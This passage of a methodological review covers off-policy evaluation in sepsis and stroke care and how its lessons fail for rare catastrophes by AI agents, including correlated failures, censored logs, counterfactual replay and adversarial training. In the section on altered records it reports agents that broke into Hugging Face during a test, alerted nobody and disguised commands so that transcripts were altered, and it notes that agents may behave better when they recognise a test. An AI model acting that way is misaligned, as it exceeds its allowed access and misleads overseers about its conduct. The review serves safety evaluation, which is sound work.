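A simpler evaluation method was no more reliable. Other researchers had plotted death rates against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended, and found the lowest death rate at a gap of zero. This is weak evidence that following the policy saves lives, because Gottesman and colleagues found similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Most recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the plot, so the curves mainly reflected the fact that sicker patients receive larger doses.

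### Severity hidden in the reward

Larger datasets have not removed these problems. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, published in August 2026, examined the choice of anti-clotting drugs for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The problem involved only two decisions per patient and six possible treatments, yet the effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients. The study therefore relied mainly on fitted Q-evaluation, a version of the direct method for sequences of decisions.

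The reward came mostly from a disability score three months after the stroke. A patient without symptoms received a final reward of 0.1, and one who died received −1.3. The learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) when the reward also included a penalty for early deterioration. The gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291) when predictions of disability and deterioration, based on each patient's condition on arrival, were subtracted from the reward. With disability after one year as the outcome, the same kind of correction reduced the gain from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

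In principle, the subtraction should shift both policies' average scores by the same amount and leave the comparison unchanged, because patients arrive in the same condition whichever policy then treats them. The original gain therefore probably came from errors in the fitted models, since the effect of treatment was small compared with the differences in severity. Patients' condition on arrival explained about 70% of the variation in disability. The study estimates that the subtraction could hide up to about 27% of a real benefit, which is too little to explain the 75% fall in the gain.

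The E-value, a standard check for confounding, did not detect the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. The E-value for the gain of 0.0101 was 18.37, which would normally suggest a very robust finding. But the E-value covers only unrecorded factors, and the problem here was severity, which the hospitals had recorded.

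### When one patient decides the result

In November 2026, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* tested a policy in which a language model proposes doses and a second model picks among them. The table shows the policy's results for 500 patients, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher is better.

| Policy | Effective sample size | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q-evaluation |
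|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 500 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Random doses | 1.0 | −1.50 | 0.40 |
| Policy modeled on the AI Clinician | 1.0 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Numerical imitation of the doctors | 2.5 | −0.48 | 0.58 |
| The study's own policy | 1.9 | 0.88 | 0.69 |

For two of these policies, one patient out of 500 carried nearly all the weight. The doubly robust estimate for random doses is outside the possible range. One method estimates that the imitation policy does far worse than the doctors it imitates, and the other estimates almost no difference. Small departures from the doctors' estimated behavior accumulated over each stay until the weights were useless.

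The study's own policy outperforms the doctors under both methods, with a doubly robust advantage of 0.21 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.30). But that estimate has an effective sample size of about two, so it is as unreliable as the others in the table. The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it appears, because both use the same fitted outcome model. At a second hospital, the researchers blended every policy with the doctors' estimated behavior until the weights met minimum standards. The estimated advantage there was 0.06, with an interval that included zero. Blending made the policy easier to evaluate but left less room to improve on the doctors.

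### Vasopressin and care that matches a rule

The most prominent recent result concerns vasopressin, a drug that doctors may add when norepinephrine, the first-choice vasopressor, is not enough. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used data from 3,608 patients in California to learn a rule for when to start the drug. The study then tested the rule on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. Under the rule, 87% of them would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31% who did. In hours when care matched the rule, the adjusted odds of death were 19% lower than when it did not (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

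OVISS compared patients whose doctors happened to act as the rule advises with patients whose doctors did not. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* describes the result as a 19% reduction compared with usual care, but both groups received usual care. The article also quotes Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, as saying that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Unlike the dose-gap plots that Gottesman and colleagues criticized, OVISS adjusted for recorded differences between patients. Unrecorded differences are a more serious concern, because the study's E-value was 1.46, which means that an unrecorded factor only moderately associated with both survival and care that matched the rule could account for the whole result.

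Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, list several possible confounders, including how soon patients received suitable antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest that earlier vasopressin may reflect closer attention from staff. Their result was also no longer statistically significant when the analysis used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight.

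Murray and colleagues cite a combined analysis of randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, in which the relative risk of death was 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. They conclude that the OVISS benefit was larger than expected. However, the OVISS figure of 0.81 is an odds ratio, not a relative risk. With about 41% of patients dying, it corresponds to a relative risk of roughly 0.85 to 0.9, which is near the lower end of the trials' interval. The trials also did not test the timing that OVISS recommends, so they cannot confirm or rule out its result.

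The evidence for VentPilot, a system for setting ventilators, is of the same kind. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) reports that patients whose care resembled VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more days without a ventilator in a group of 283, and 3.1 more in a group of 1,011 at another hospital. Nobody had assigned these patients to treatment guided by VentPilot.

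### Tests on new patients

As of late 2026, no trial that assigned patients to any of these learned policies appears to have reported results. The AI Clinician has come closest. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) assessed its safety against four clinical hazards defined in advance. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes an earlier study in which off-duty doctors saw the program's output for batches of patient data, and a plan to run it at the bedside in four intensive care units. According to its registry entry, also titled *AI Clinician XP2*, the bedside study was planned to enrol 64 patients and finish in June 2023. The entry was last updated in February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown. The study was observational, so even a good result would not have shown that the program saves lives.

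HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the OVISS researchers plan to use their model in real clinical settings. More generally, the sepsis review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026) notes a lack of prospective studies demonstrating outcomes.

### The field's working rules

Researchers have drawn practical rules from these failures, and the first is to stay close to current practice. Gottesman and colleagues advise limiting a policy to actions that doctors have taken often enough to evaluate. They expect researchers to be able to use records to identify which existing decisions worked best, but not to discover an excellent treatment that nobody has tried. Sun and Tang apply this advice by excluding actions that doctors were unlikely to take in a given state.

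Sun and Tang also soften the policy before evaluating it, so that it follows the recommendation 90% of the time and otherwise acts as the doctors would. No patient's weight is then exactly zero, but each decision that departs from the recommendation still multiplies the weight by 0.1. Three such decisions multiply it by 0.001, before counting the decisions that matched.

Researchers should also report the effective sample size and check which patients carry the most weight. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, these patients' short stays were as informative as their small number. Researchers should also try several estimators, preferably ones that do not share a model. The stroke study turns this advice into a six-step checklist, which includes fitted Q-evaluation, checks for both kinds of confounding, a comparison with methods outside reinforcement learning, and a test of whether results hold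 across subgroups. It found that three highly cited papers, including the original AI Clinician paper, had not reported the first step. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations to the lack of a standard procedure.

Murray and colleagues offer doctors a broader checklist, which covers whether the reward reflects what matters to patients, whether the study compared the policy with sensible simple rules, and whether the result is plausible given earlier trials. They find that the simple rules used in OVISS were a weak comparison, because they started vasopressin later than current evidence supports.

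The last rule is to run a randomized trial before relying on the policy. A trial already under way, VASSPR, may show whether starting vasopressin early helps. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and a primary completion date of July 2026. According to the University of Aberdeen, the trial randomizes groups of patients to a lower or a higher threshold for starting the drug. The lower threshold is a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while the OVISS rule typically starts vasopressin at 0.2 and doctors in that study typically started it at 0.37. VASSPR does not test the OVISS rule itself, which also depends on organ failure, blood lactate and the time since shock began.

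## Where clinical lessons fail for rare catastrophes

Hospitals can use old records to judge a new treatment rule, at least roughly. Applying this method to a new AI agent policy relies on six premises that hold in medicine but are much weaker for catastrophic AI behavior. Bad outcomes in medicine are common enough to appear in the records. Doctors differ, so the records include alternatives to any one doctor's choice. Patients are numerous and nearly independent of one another. They do not react to the evaluation. The loss from each bad outcome is bounded, and the record continues after it. Finally, researchers can run a trial before anyone relies on the result.

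### Common deaths and differing doctors

About 21% of the sepsis patients that Gottesman and colleagues studied died, so the test group of 3,855 included about 800 deaths. That is enough to estimate the death rate under the doctors' policy with a typical error of about 3% of its value. The old server policy would have to make 40 million decisions to destroy about 800 files.

The sepsis data had too few patients whose treatment matched the learned policy. Keeping the policy close to what doctors do increases the number of matching patients, but it doesn't provide examples of catastrophes when the log contains none.

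Doctors disagree about how to treat sepsis, so the vasopressin study included both patients who received the drug and patients who didn't. Treatment records like these can show which decisions worked best, but only where some doctors did better than others with similar patients.

People who oversee AI agents may disagree about when to archive a file, but they will usually agree about the worst actions and prevent all of them, so a command that every experienced administrator avoids is probably dangerous. But they might also avoid it because it is slow or unfamiliar, and the log would look the same.

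### Copies of one model

One patient's death from sepsis hardly changes the next patient's chances, so a thousand patients provide nearly a thousand separate pieces of evidence. Copies of an AI model all have the same faults, so a thousand of them provide far fewer.

Suppose a thousand companies each run a copy of the server agent, and each copy has a 1% chance per year of wiping its server. If the copies fail independently, about ten companies lose a server each year, and the chance of a year without any loss is about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose instead that a single event, such as an update to widely used backup software, triggers the same fault in every copy at once. The yearly risk to each company is still 1%, but 99 years out of 100 pass without a loss, and in the other year all thousand companies lose their servers. One clean year is then only one trial and provides almost no evidence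 about the risk, but an analyst who counted it as a thousand independent trials would put the upper bound on the yearly risk at 0.3%. A shared fault makes a clean year more likely, so a clean year is much weaker evidence that the risk is low.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much it helps to average over more agents. If the agents' deviations from ideal behavior have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the average deviation of N agents has a variance of

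(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Averaging over more models reduces the independent part of their variation but not the part they share. Ross and colleagues tested seven language models on 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remainder was correlated across models, and more strongly for more capable ones. Averaging over an unlimited number of such models would leave a variance of 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model, which is about what averaging two independent models would achieve. In a simulated market, the correlation did no harm when the models had accurate information, and adding AI traders brought prices closer to true values. But when every trader read the same misleading commentary, the pricing error rose to five to seven times its baseline.

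Developers often hope to catch one program's mistakes with another. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with an expected 115 if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Letting three programs vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and about two-thirds of the groups never failed. If failures had been independent, the average for groups of three would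 have been below one.

Using more varied models helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 language models compose their answers by checking how well two models' answers to the same prompt compress together. Pairs that differed more were less likely to give the same wrong answers on unrelated tests, though the relationship was modest. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that when agents built on one model all make the same mistake, their agreement can make the wrong answer look reliable.

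Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that findings of excessive agreement depend on how often the analyst assumes independent models would agree, and on which models and questions the analyst includes. Some choices make the excess virtually disappear. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for correlation, but it matters less for safety. If one difficult input makes every copy of a model destroy its files, the companies suffer the same loss whether or not other models would have found that input difficult too.

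### Altered and missing records

A patient's infection takes the same course whether or not a researcher will later read the chart, but an AI agent may recognize a test and behave more carefully than it does at work, so its test record may be cleaner than its record in use. An agent may also alter the record itself. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) reports that none of the roughly 1,200 agents involved alerted OpenAI, and that a trick for disguising commands altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined.

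Even an accurate record may end before the event of interest, for example because a patient moves away after a month. Statisticians call such a record censored. The researcher knows only that the patient survived at least that long. Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026) show in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* that standard off-policy estimators underestimate survival if they treat the end of every record as a death. They correct this by dividing by the probability that a record is still running. Suppose 90% of patients survive for a month, and the hospital keeps in touch with 80% of the survivors. A researcher who counts only patients known to be alive after a month finds 72%, and dividing by 0.8 gives the correct 90%.

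This works only if patients with the same recorded condition and treatment leave the study for reasons unrelated to how long they will survive. A catastrophe that ends its own record violates this assumption. In the earlier example, a thousand companies each discard the log if they lose a file. About 368 of them finish their 2,000 decisions with a clean log, and the other logs stop early. If an analyst treats the stopped logs as ordinary censoring, they will estimate that each log had a 36.8% chance of still running at the end. Dividing the 36.8% of companies with a complete log by that figure gives a 100% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, when the true chance is 37%. Counting every stopped log as a failure is cruder but gives the right answer here. If some logs had stopped for harmless reasons, this count would overstate the risk, but a cautious company could still use the estimate as an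 upper limit on the risk.

### Outcomes that death leaves undefined

After a patient dies, outcomes such as a disability score are undefined rather than missing, which statisticians call truncation by death. Comparing only the survivors is misleading because the policy affects who survives. In the surviving server logs, the target policy frees 6 GB per decision, compared with about 2.2 GB under the old policy. That comparison favors the target policy, but it leaves out the 632 companies that lost files.

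*Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* (Huang and Jiang, 2026) groups patients by whether they would survive only with treatment, only without it, either way, or neither way. Only patients who would survive either way have two outcomes to compare, and nobody can tell exactly which patients they are.

Suppose that 80% of patients survive without treatment and 90% with it, and that 70% of treated survivors recover fully. If the treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, 80% of patients would survive either way and the treatment saves another 10%. The records do not show which treated survivors belong to which group, so they give only a range for the recovery rate among those who would have survived either way. That rate is 66% if everyone saved by the treatment recovers fully, and 79% if none of them does.

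Huang and Jiang choose the policy with the best worst-case performance within such ranges, among those that keep at least as many patients alive as the existing policy. Putting survival first makes sense for catastrophes too, but the method requires data on who died. Hospitals record this, while a company that discards its logs has no equivalent record. The method also assumes that the treatment never causes a death. The equivalent assumption for a new agent policy is that it never causes a catastrophe the old policy would have avoided, but whether that is true is what the company is trying to find out.

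Hospitals can manage both problems because somebody is left after each death to record it and treat the next patient differently, but a large enough catastrophe may leave nobody to do this.

### How medicine finds rare harms

If hospital records lead researchers to a wrong conclusion, they can correct it with a trial, and they can stop the trial early if too many patients die. But a trial of a policy that may be catastrophic could cause the catastrophe, and if the harm is rare enough, it probably won't show up in the trial anyway. Yet doctors do discover side effects too rare for ordinary trials to detect.

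In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. Some infants in the studies before licensing had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine folds into another. The CDC's 1999 report *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* lists 5 cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 among 4,633 unvaccinated infants, a difference that was not statistically significant.

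The next step was surveillance, in which doctors, parents and manufacturers report suspected side effects to a national database and analysts compare the number of reports with the number expected by chance. By July 1999 the database held 15 reports of intussusception after about 1.5 million doses. Infants also develop the condition without the vaccine, and 14 to 16 cases would be expected by chance in the week after that many doses. The total was therefore no more than expected by chance, but doctors report only some of the cases they see, and 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Early figures from Minnesota and California also suggested a higher risk. The evidence was inconclusive, but CDC recommended postponing vaccination because more data would arrive before the next rotavirus season in most of the country.

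Researchers then ran a case-control study, which starts from the outcome and looks back at the exposure. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* compared 429 infants with the condition to 1,763 healthy infants of the same age from the same hospitals. Of the sick infants, 74 (17%) had received the vaccine, compared with 226 (13%) of the healthy ones. The difference was much larger 3 to 14 days after a first dose, when the odds of intussusception were 21.7 times as high (95% interval 9.6 to 48.9), as Yen, Healy and colleagues report in *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (2016). They estimate the extra risk at about one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, so the studies before licensing would have contained only about one extra case. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999.

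To see why researchers can start from the outcome, suppose a population contains a vaccinated and b unvaccinated infants with the condition, and c vaccinated and d unvaccinated infants without it. The researchers take all the sick infants and a random fraction f of the healthy ones. The odds of vaccination are a/b among the sick infants and fc/fd, or c/d, among the healthy ones. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio:

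(a/b) / (c/d) = ad/bc

This is also the odds of falling ill with the vaccine divided by the odds without it, (a/c) / (b/d). The fraction f cancels, so researchers need only a few healthy infants for each sick one. For a rare condition, the odds ratio nearly equals the relative risk. To find 429 cases by following healthy infants instead, researchers would have had to watch about 840,000 of them for a year.

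The design still needs cases, because without any the ratio is 0/0. The server companies could use it if they pooled their incidents. A million decisions under the old policy would destroy about 20 files, each through an overwrite. A random sample of 80 harmless decisions would include only one or two overwrites. Those 100 records would be enough to identify overwriting as the danger. Even one destroyed file would be useful evidence, because only 2% of decisions are overwrites.

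Another design, the self-controlled case series, includes only infants who had intussusception. It compares the period just after a dose with other periods in the same infants' lives, so lasting differences between infants cannot distort the result. Yen and colleagues describe a study of 753 cases in Mexico, which found that a later rotavirus vaccine made intussusception about 6.5 times as likely in the week after the first dose.

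US regulators required much larger trials for the later vaccines. In *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human–bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine*, intussusception occurred within a year in 12 of 34,035 vaccinated infants and 15 of 34,003 who received a placebo. Surveillance in some countries still found roughly 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 infants for the two later vaccines. Health authorities kept using them because the benefits were far greater. In Mexico, vaccinating the children born in one year prevents an estimated 663 deaths and causes 2. A standard of "not even once" for AI catastrophes would rule out this kind of trade, even when the benefits are far greater.

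Drug-safety methods are useful for AI failures that ruin one company but leave others able to report them. These methods have no cases to work with if a catastrophe has never happened anywhere or would leave nobody to report it.

### Advantages that AI developers have

AI developers have some advantages over hospitals. Their software can record everything the agent read before acting and the exact probability of each action. If the agent chooses at random, with probabilities that depend only on those recorded inputs, no hidden factor can influence both its choice and the outcome. Confounding can still occur if a person approves or changes the agent's choices for reasons that aren't in the log.

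Developers can also restore a copy of the server to an earlier state and rerun the agent from there a thousand times, while a doctor can treat a given patient at a given moment only once.

Developers' biggest advantage with catastrophes is that they can intercept many actions before they take effect. If the server holds each overwrite until a check confirms that another copy of the file exists, it can block and log an attempt to overwrite a sole copy. The target policy would make about five such attempts in 10,000 decisions, and investigators could use the blocked attempts as cases in a case-control study. However, if the check catches nine attempts in ten, the chance of losing at least one file over those 10,000 decisions is still 39%. Developers also have to know which actions to hold, and the check would not prevent harm that builds up through many steps that each look harmless.

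### Which clinical rules carry over

| Clinical rule | For rare catastrophes |
|---|---|
| Ask experts to review where the new policy departs from current practice | Keep it, because it needs no bad outcomes in the log |
| Report the effective sample size | Also report how many catastrophes the estimate is based on, give an upper bound on the risk, and do not count copies of one model as independent |
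| Run a trial before relying on the policy | Run it on a copy of the system, or hold irreversible actions until someone has checked them |
| Compare several estimators | Misleading for a clean log, because importance sampling, the doubly robust estimator and a model fitted to the log all give zero |
| Stay near current practice | Misleading if current practice has a rare failure that nobody has seen |

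Expert review is more useful here than in medicine. In the server case, reviewers would immediately see that overwrites were about to rise from 2% of decisions to 50%. An administrator who knew that some files had no second copy could recognize the danger without any data on losses.

Staying near current practice works in medicine because doctors know roughly how many patients die under it. For agents, the same rule guarantees that if a new policy never makes any action more than twice as likely as the old policy did, its risk per decision is at most twice the old risk. But the company does not know the old risk. The old server policy destroys one file in every 50,000 decisions on average, even though its log shows no destroyed files. If a thousand companies adopt it unchanged and make 10,000 decisions each, they will lose about 200 files. The rule could also stop them from fixing the problem.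 An agent that made a backup before every overwrite would be much safer, but a company that kept to logged actions would reject it because the log contains no backups.

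## Counterfactual and hypothetical outcomes

An administrator can see the danger of overwriting a file that has no second copy even if the log contains no such overwrite. Such reasoning can address different questions. The average effect of a policy is what would happen over many decisions if the agent followed it, such as one lost file per 2,000 decisions. A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened in one recorded case if the agent had acted differently. For example, if the agent archived a customer list on Monday, someone might ask whether the list would have survived an overwrite. In a hypothetical case, someone invents a server, a request and a series of commands, and asks a judge whether the result would be a catastrophe.

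The company needs to know the average effect to decide whether to deploy the target policy. Counterfactual and hypothetical cases help if they provide information about danger that the logged outcomes lack.

### Replaying one recorded case

Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, answer counterfactual questions with a structural causal model, which divides the world into hidden circumstances that the agent cannot influence and fixed rules that turn those circumstances and the agent's actions into outcomes. In their example, Alice took the better-paid of two jobs and now wonders how the other would have gone. She can use what she has since learned about both companies to imagine it.

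For the customer list, suppose that a log entry from Friday mentions a copy on another server, dated the month before. The inference then takes three steps:

1. Infer the hidden circumstances from everything in the record, including what came later. The list had a second copy on Monday.
2. Change the action from archiving to overwriting, and leave everything else as it was.
3. Replay the case under the model's rules. The overwrite removes one copy, the other remains, and the company loses nothing.

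Averaging such answers over all the logged cases gives the policy's average effect if the model is right. Simulating new cases would give the same average, but the situations would have to be generated, while replay starts from real ones. Buesing and colleagues therefore expect replay to do better when the rules are easy to model but the variety of situations is hard to model. They found improvements in a puzzle where an agent pushes boxes around a grid it can barely see. The agent cannot pull a box back, so many mistakes are permanent.

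Replay can help a great deal with rare catastrophes. Suppose the company's inventory shows which of the 9,800 archived files had no second copy at the time. There should be about ten. If the engineers know that overwriting destroys a file exactly when no other copy exists, they can conclude that it would have destroyed these files. The target policy overwrites half of all files, so its estimated risk is 0.5 × 10/10,000 = 0.0005, which is correct. No file has been lost, and the typical error is about 32%, compared with 224% for importance sampling.

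The improvement comes from the inventory and the engineers' rule. With a model fitted to the clean log alone, every replay would end happily.

### Different models that fit the same data

A counterfactual can remain unknown even when the average effects are known perfectly. Suppose tests on copied servers show that purging and overwriting each destroy one file in 1,000. Both commands might destroy the same files, those without a second copy. Or purging might destroy different files, those whose second copy is only a link to the original. If an overwrite has just destroyed a file, a purge would also have destroyed it in the first case but would have spared it in the second. The failure rates are the same in both cases, so they don't determine whether a purge would have spared the file.

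Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Chance under the action taken | Chance under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |

The action led to outcome 2. Suppose the hidden circumstance is a random number between 0 and 1, and the model assigns each outcome a section of that range, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. The number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, numbers in that section produce outcome 3, so outcome 3 is the counterfactual. If the model orders the outcomes 1, 2, 4, 3, the same number produces outcome 4 under the alternative action. Both models match every probability in the table, so no experiment that takes one action per case can distinguish them.

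Oberst and Sontag choose between such models by assuming that the outcome changes only to one whose probability has risen relative to that of the observed outcome. This rules out a change from outcome 2 to outcome 3, because outcome 3 became less likely under the alternative while outcome 2 did not. They acknowledge that data cannot test the assumption.

AI developers can sometimes avoid the problem by restoring a snapshot of the server and running the other command on the same file. This works to the extent that the snapshot captures everything that matters. For the linked files, that would include the links.

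Counterfactuals can also show people which cases to check. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, Oberst and Sontag generated records of 1,000 patients under a good policy, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, and learned a new policy from the remaining data. Importance sampling and the fitted model both gave the new policy a higher estimated value than the old one, although it was much worse. The counterfactual estimate was just as wrong, but it also identified particular patients, about 10% of the total, who had died and supposedly would have lived under the new policy. A doctor who checked one of these patients' charts would see that the new policy stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The model missed this because it had no glucose data.

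When a log contains no disasters, the interesting cases are those in which the model predicts a disaster under the new policy. A reviewer could check these cases only if the model already includes some way for a disaster to happen.

### Asking experts about untaken actions

An expert, rather than a causal model, can supply the missing outcomes. In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) suppose that clinicians review recorded decisions and estimate how the patient would have fared under the treatments the doctors did not choose.

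Adding these annotations to the log as extra cases would distort it. Tang and Wiens give an example with two equally common situations. The outcome is always 1 in the first and always 0 in the second, so every policy has an average outcome of 0.5. If an expert annotates only a case of the first situation, that situation makes up two-thirds of the data, and the estimate for a new policy becomes 2/3.

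Their estimator keeps each case's total weight at 1 and divides it between the recorded outcome and the annotations. When every untaken action has an annotation and all actions get equal weight, the estimate for a single decision is

π(a|s) × c + Σ π(a′|s) × g(a′)

where a is the action taken, c is its recorded outcome, and g(a′) is the expert's estimate for each other action a′. The large importance weights have disappeared. The estimator is unbiased if the annotations are right on average, even for actions that never appear in the log.

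Tang and Wiens tested a version for sequences on the same sepsis simulator, with 50 datasets of 1,000 patients each.

| Method | Typical error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling without annotations | 0.113 | 77 |
| Perfect annotations | 0.013 | 994 |
| Annotations that assume the old policy continues afterwards | 0.070 | 994 |
| The same annotations, corrected with a fitted model | 0.028 | 994 |

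The third row is more realistic than the second, because a clinician can more easily imagine one changed treatment followed by normal care than a whole course of treatment under an unfamiliar policy. Random noise in the annotations did little damage, and filling in missing annotations with a fitted model helped. But Tang and Wiens took all the annotations from the simulator and did not ask any clinicians for them.

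On the clean server log, this method keeps outside knowledge that the doubly robust estimator erased. If an expert puts the risk of overwriting at 0.002 for every archived file, the estimate for the target policy is 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.00098. The 200 recorded overwrites lower the estimate by only 2%.

The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the expert's opinion, and if the expert is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the estimate. An error of 0.01 would hardly matter on the sepsis scale, which runs from −1 to 1, but it is ten times the true risk of overwriting a file. The effective sample size does not reflect such errors, because it would be the full 10,000 even if the expert had entered the same guess 9,800 times.

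### Counterfactual harm

A new policy can be better on average and still leave some people worse off than the old one would have. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) define the harm rate of an action as the share of people for whom it leads to a worse outcome than a reference action would have. They subtract a penalty proportional to this rate from the outcome, then learn a policy in the usual way. On records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, a policy that ignored harm scored 6.1 with a harm rate of 27%. Their policies scored between 4.9 and 5.7, with harm rates between 6.5% and 13%.

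These harm rates depend on an assumption about how strongly a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are correlated. Researchers cannot measure this correlation from data, because each patient gets only one treatment at a time. The paper recommends trying several values for the correlation. In the server example, switching from overwriting to purging has a harm rate of zero if both commands destroy the same files, and 0.1% if they destroy different ones.

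*Counterfactual Harm* (2025) objects to using such rates to choose between treatments, partly because nobody can observe the joint outcomes and partly because the resulting ranking can be circular. Suppose treatment A gives three patients scores of 3, 2 and 1, treatment B gives them 2, 1 and 3, and treatment C gives them 1, 3 and 2. Then A is better than B for two of the three patients, B is better than C for two, and C is better than A for two.

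*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, 2026) extends the standard axioms of rational choice from the outcome that happens to the full set of outcomes that could have happened, and shows that preferences about harm and regret can be coherent under the extended axioms. According to the paper, data can identify the value of a decision when these preferences add up a separate term for each possible outcome.

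Most of this dispute can be set aside for catastrophes. An action's harm rate, the probability that it causes a catastrophe the reference action would have avoided, is at most its total probability of causing a catastrophe, however the outcomes of the two actions are correlated. A company that keeps the risk of losing any file close to zero therefore also keeps its harm rate close to zero. Counterfactual harm matters more where some losses are acceptable and people disagree about who should bear them.

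### An oracle for imagined catastrophes

In a simple 2016 model of learning with catastrophes, the learner has access to an oracle that can judge whether any transcript of observations and actions is catastrophic. The transcript need not be a record of real events, so training can start before the agent does anything real. The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and the observations were plausible enough that it should have coped with them. The agent cannot consult the oracle while it works, unlike an agent whose overseer can block its actions, and a single real catastrophe counts as failure.

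With unlimited questions, the developer can run the agent in every possible environment before each real task. If any run produces a catastrophic transcript, the developer adds it to the training data with a reward of −1, retrains the agent and searches again. A competent learner needs only a limited number of these corrections before the search finds no more catastrophic transcripts.

Searching every possible course of events for a catastrophe is difficult because there are so many. An environment that can show the agent one of ten things at each of 100 steps has 10^100 possible courses. Adversarial training replaces the full search with a second learner, the adversary, which acts as the environment and earns a reward whenever the agent does something catastrophic. The agent starts real work once the adversary has failed many times in a row. If the adversary fails 3,000 times against a fixed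 agent, the rule of three bounds its chance of success at 0.001 per attempt. This bound applies only to that adversary, and real servers may produce situations it never tried.

The model also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. This cannot hold if the oracle judges only outcomes and the environment can do anything. In some possible environment, the disks catch fire as soon as the agent starts, and every policy loses the files. One solution is to limit what the environment can do. The other is to have the oracle judge decisions, so that purging files without checking for copies counts against the agent but the fire does not. The agent then learns to avoid actions that it could have known were dangerous. This goal is weaker than preventing every catastrophe, but it may be the only reasonable one.

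### Hypothetical behavior before language models

In 2019, a method called ReQueST put a version of this idea into practice. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, first trained a model of how the environment responds to actions. The method then used this model to invent sequences of behavior and asked a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model, which predicts the user's labels, learned from the answers. The method looked for four types of sequence:

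| Sequence shown to the user | Purpose |
|---|---|
| One on which several copies of the reward model disagree most | To settle uncertain cases |
| One with the highest predicted reward | To find bad behavior that the model rates as good |
| One with the lowest predicted reward | To collect examples of unsafe behavior |
| One as different as possible from earlier sequences | To cover more kinds of behavior |

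In a navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. ReQueST's reward model recognized 100% of the unsafe states, although the agent had not entered any while learning from the labels, and the deployed agent never fell into the trap. The comparison methods could collect labels only for behavior that the agent had carried out in training. They learned to recognize none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

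Reddy and colleagues designed the task to make this difference large. The agent started near the goal and far from the trap in training, but near the trap in the test. The user was a program that knew where the trap was. The environment model came from random exploration, which might itself enter unsafe states, so the researchers suggested using safe expert demonstrations instead.

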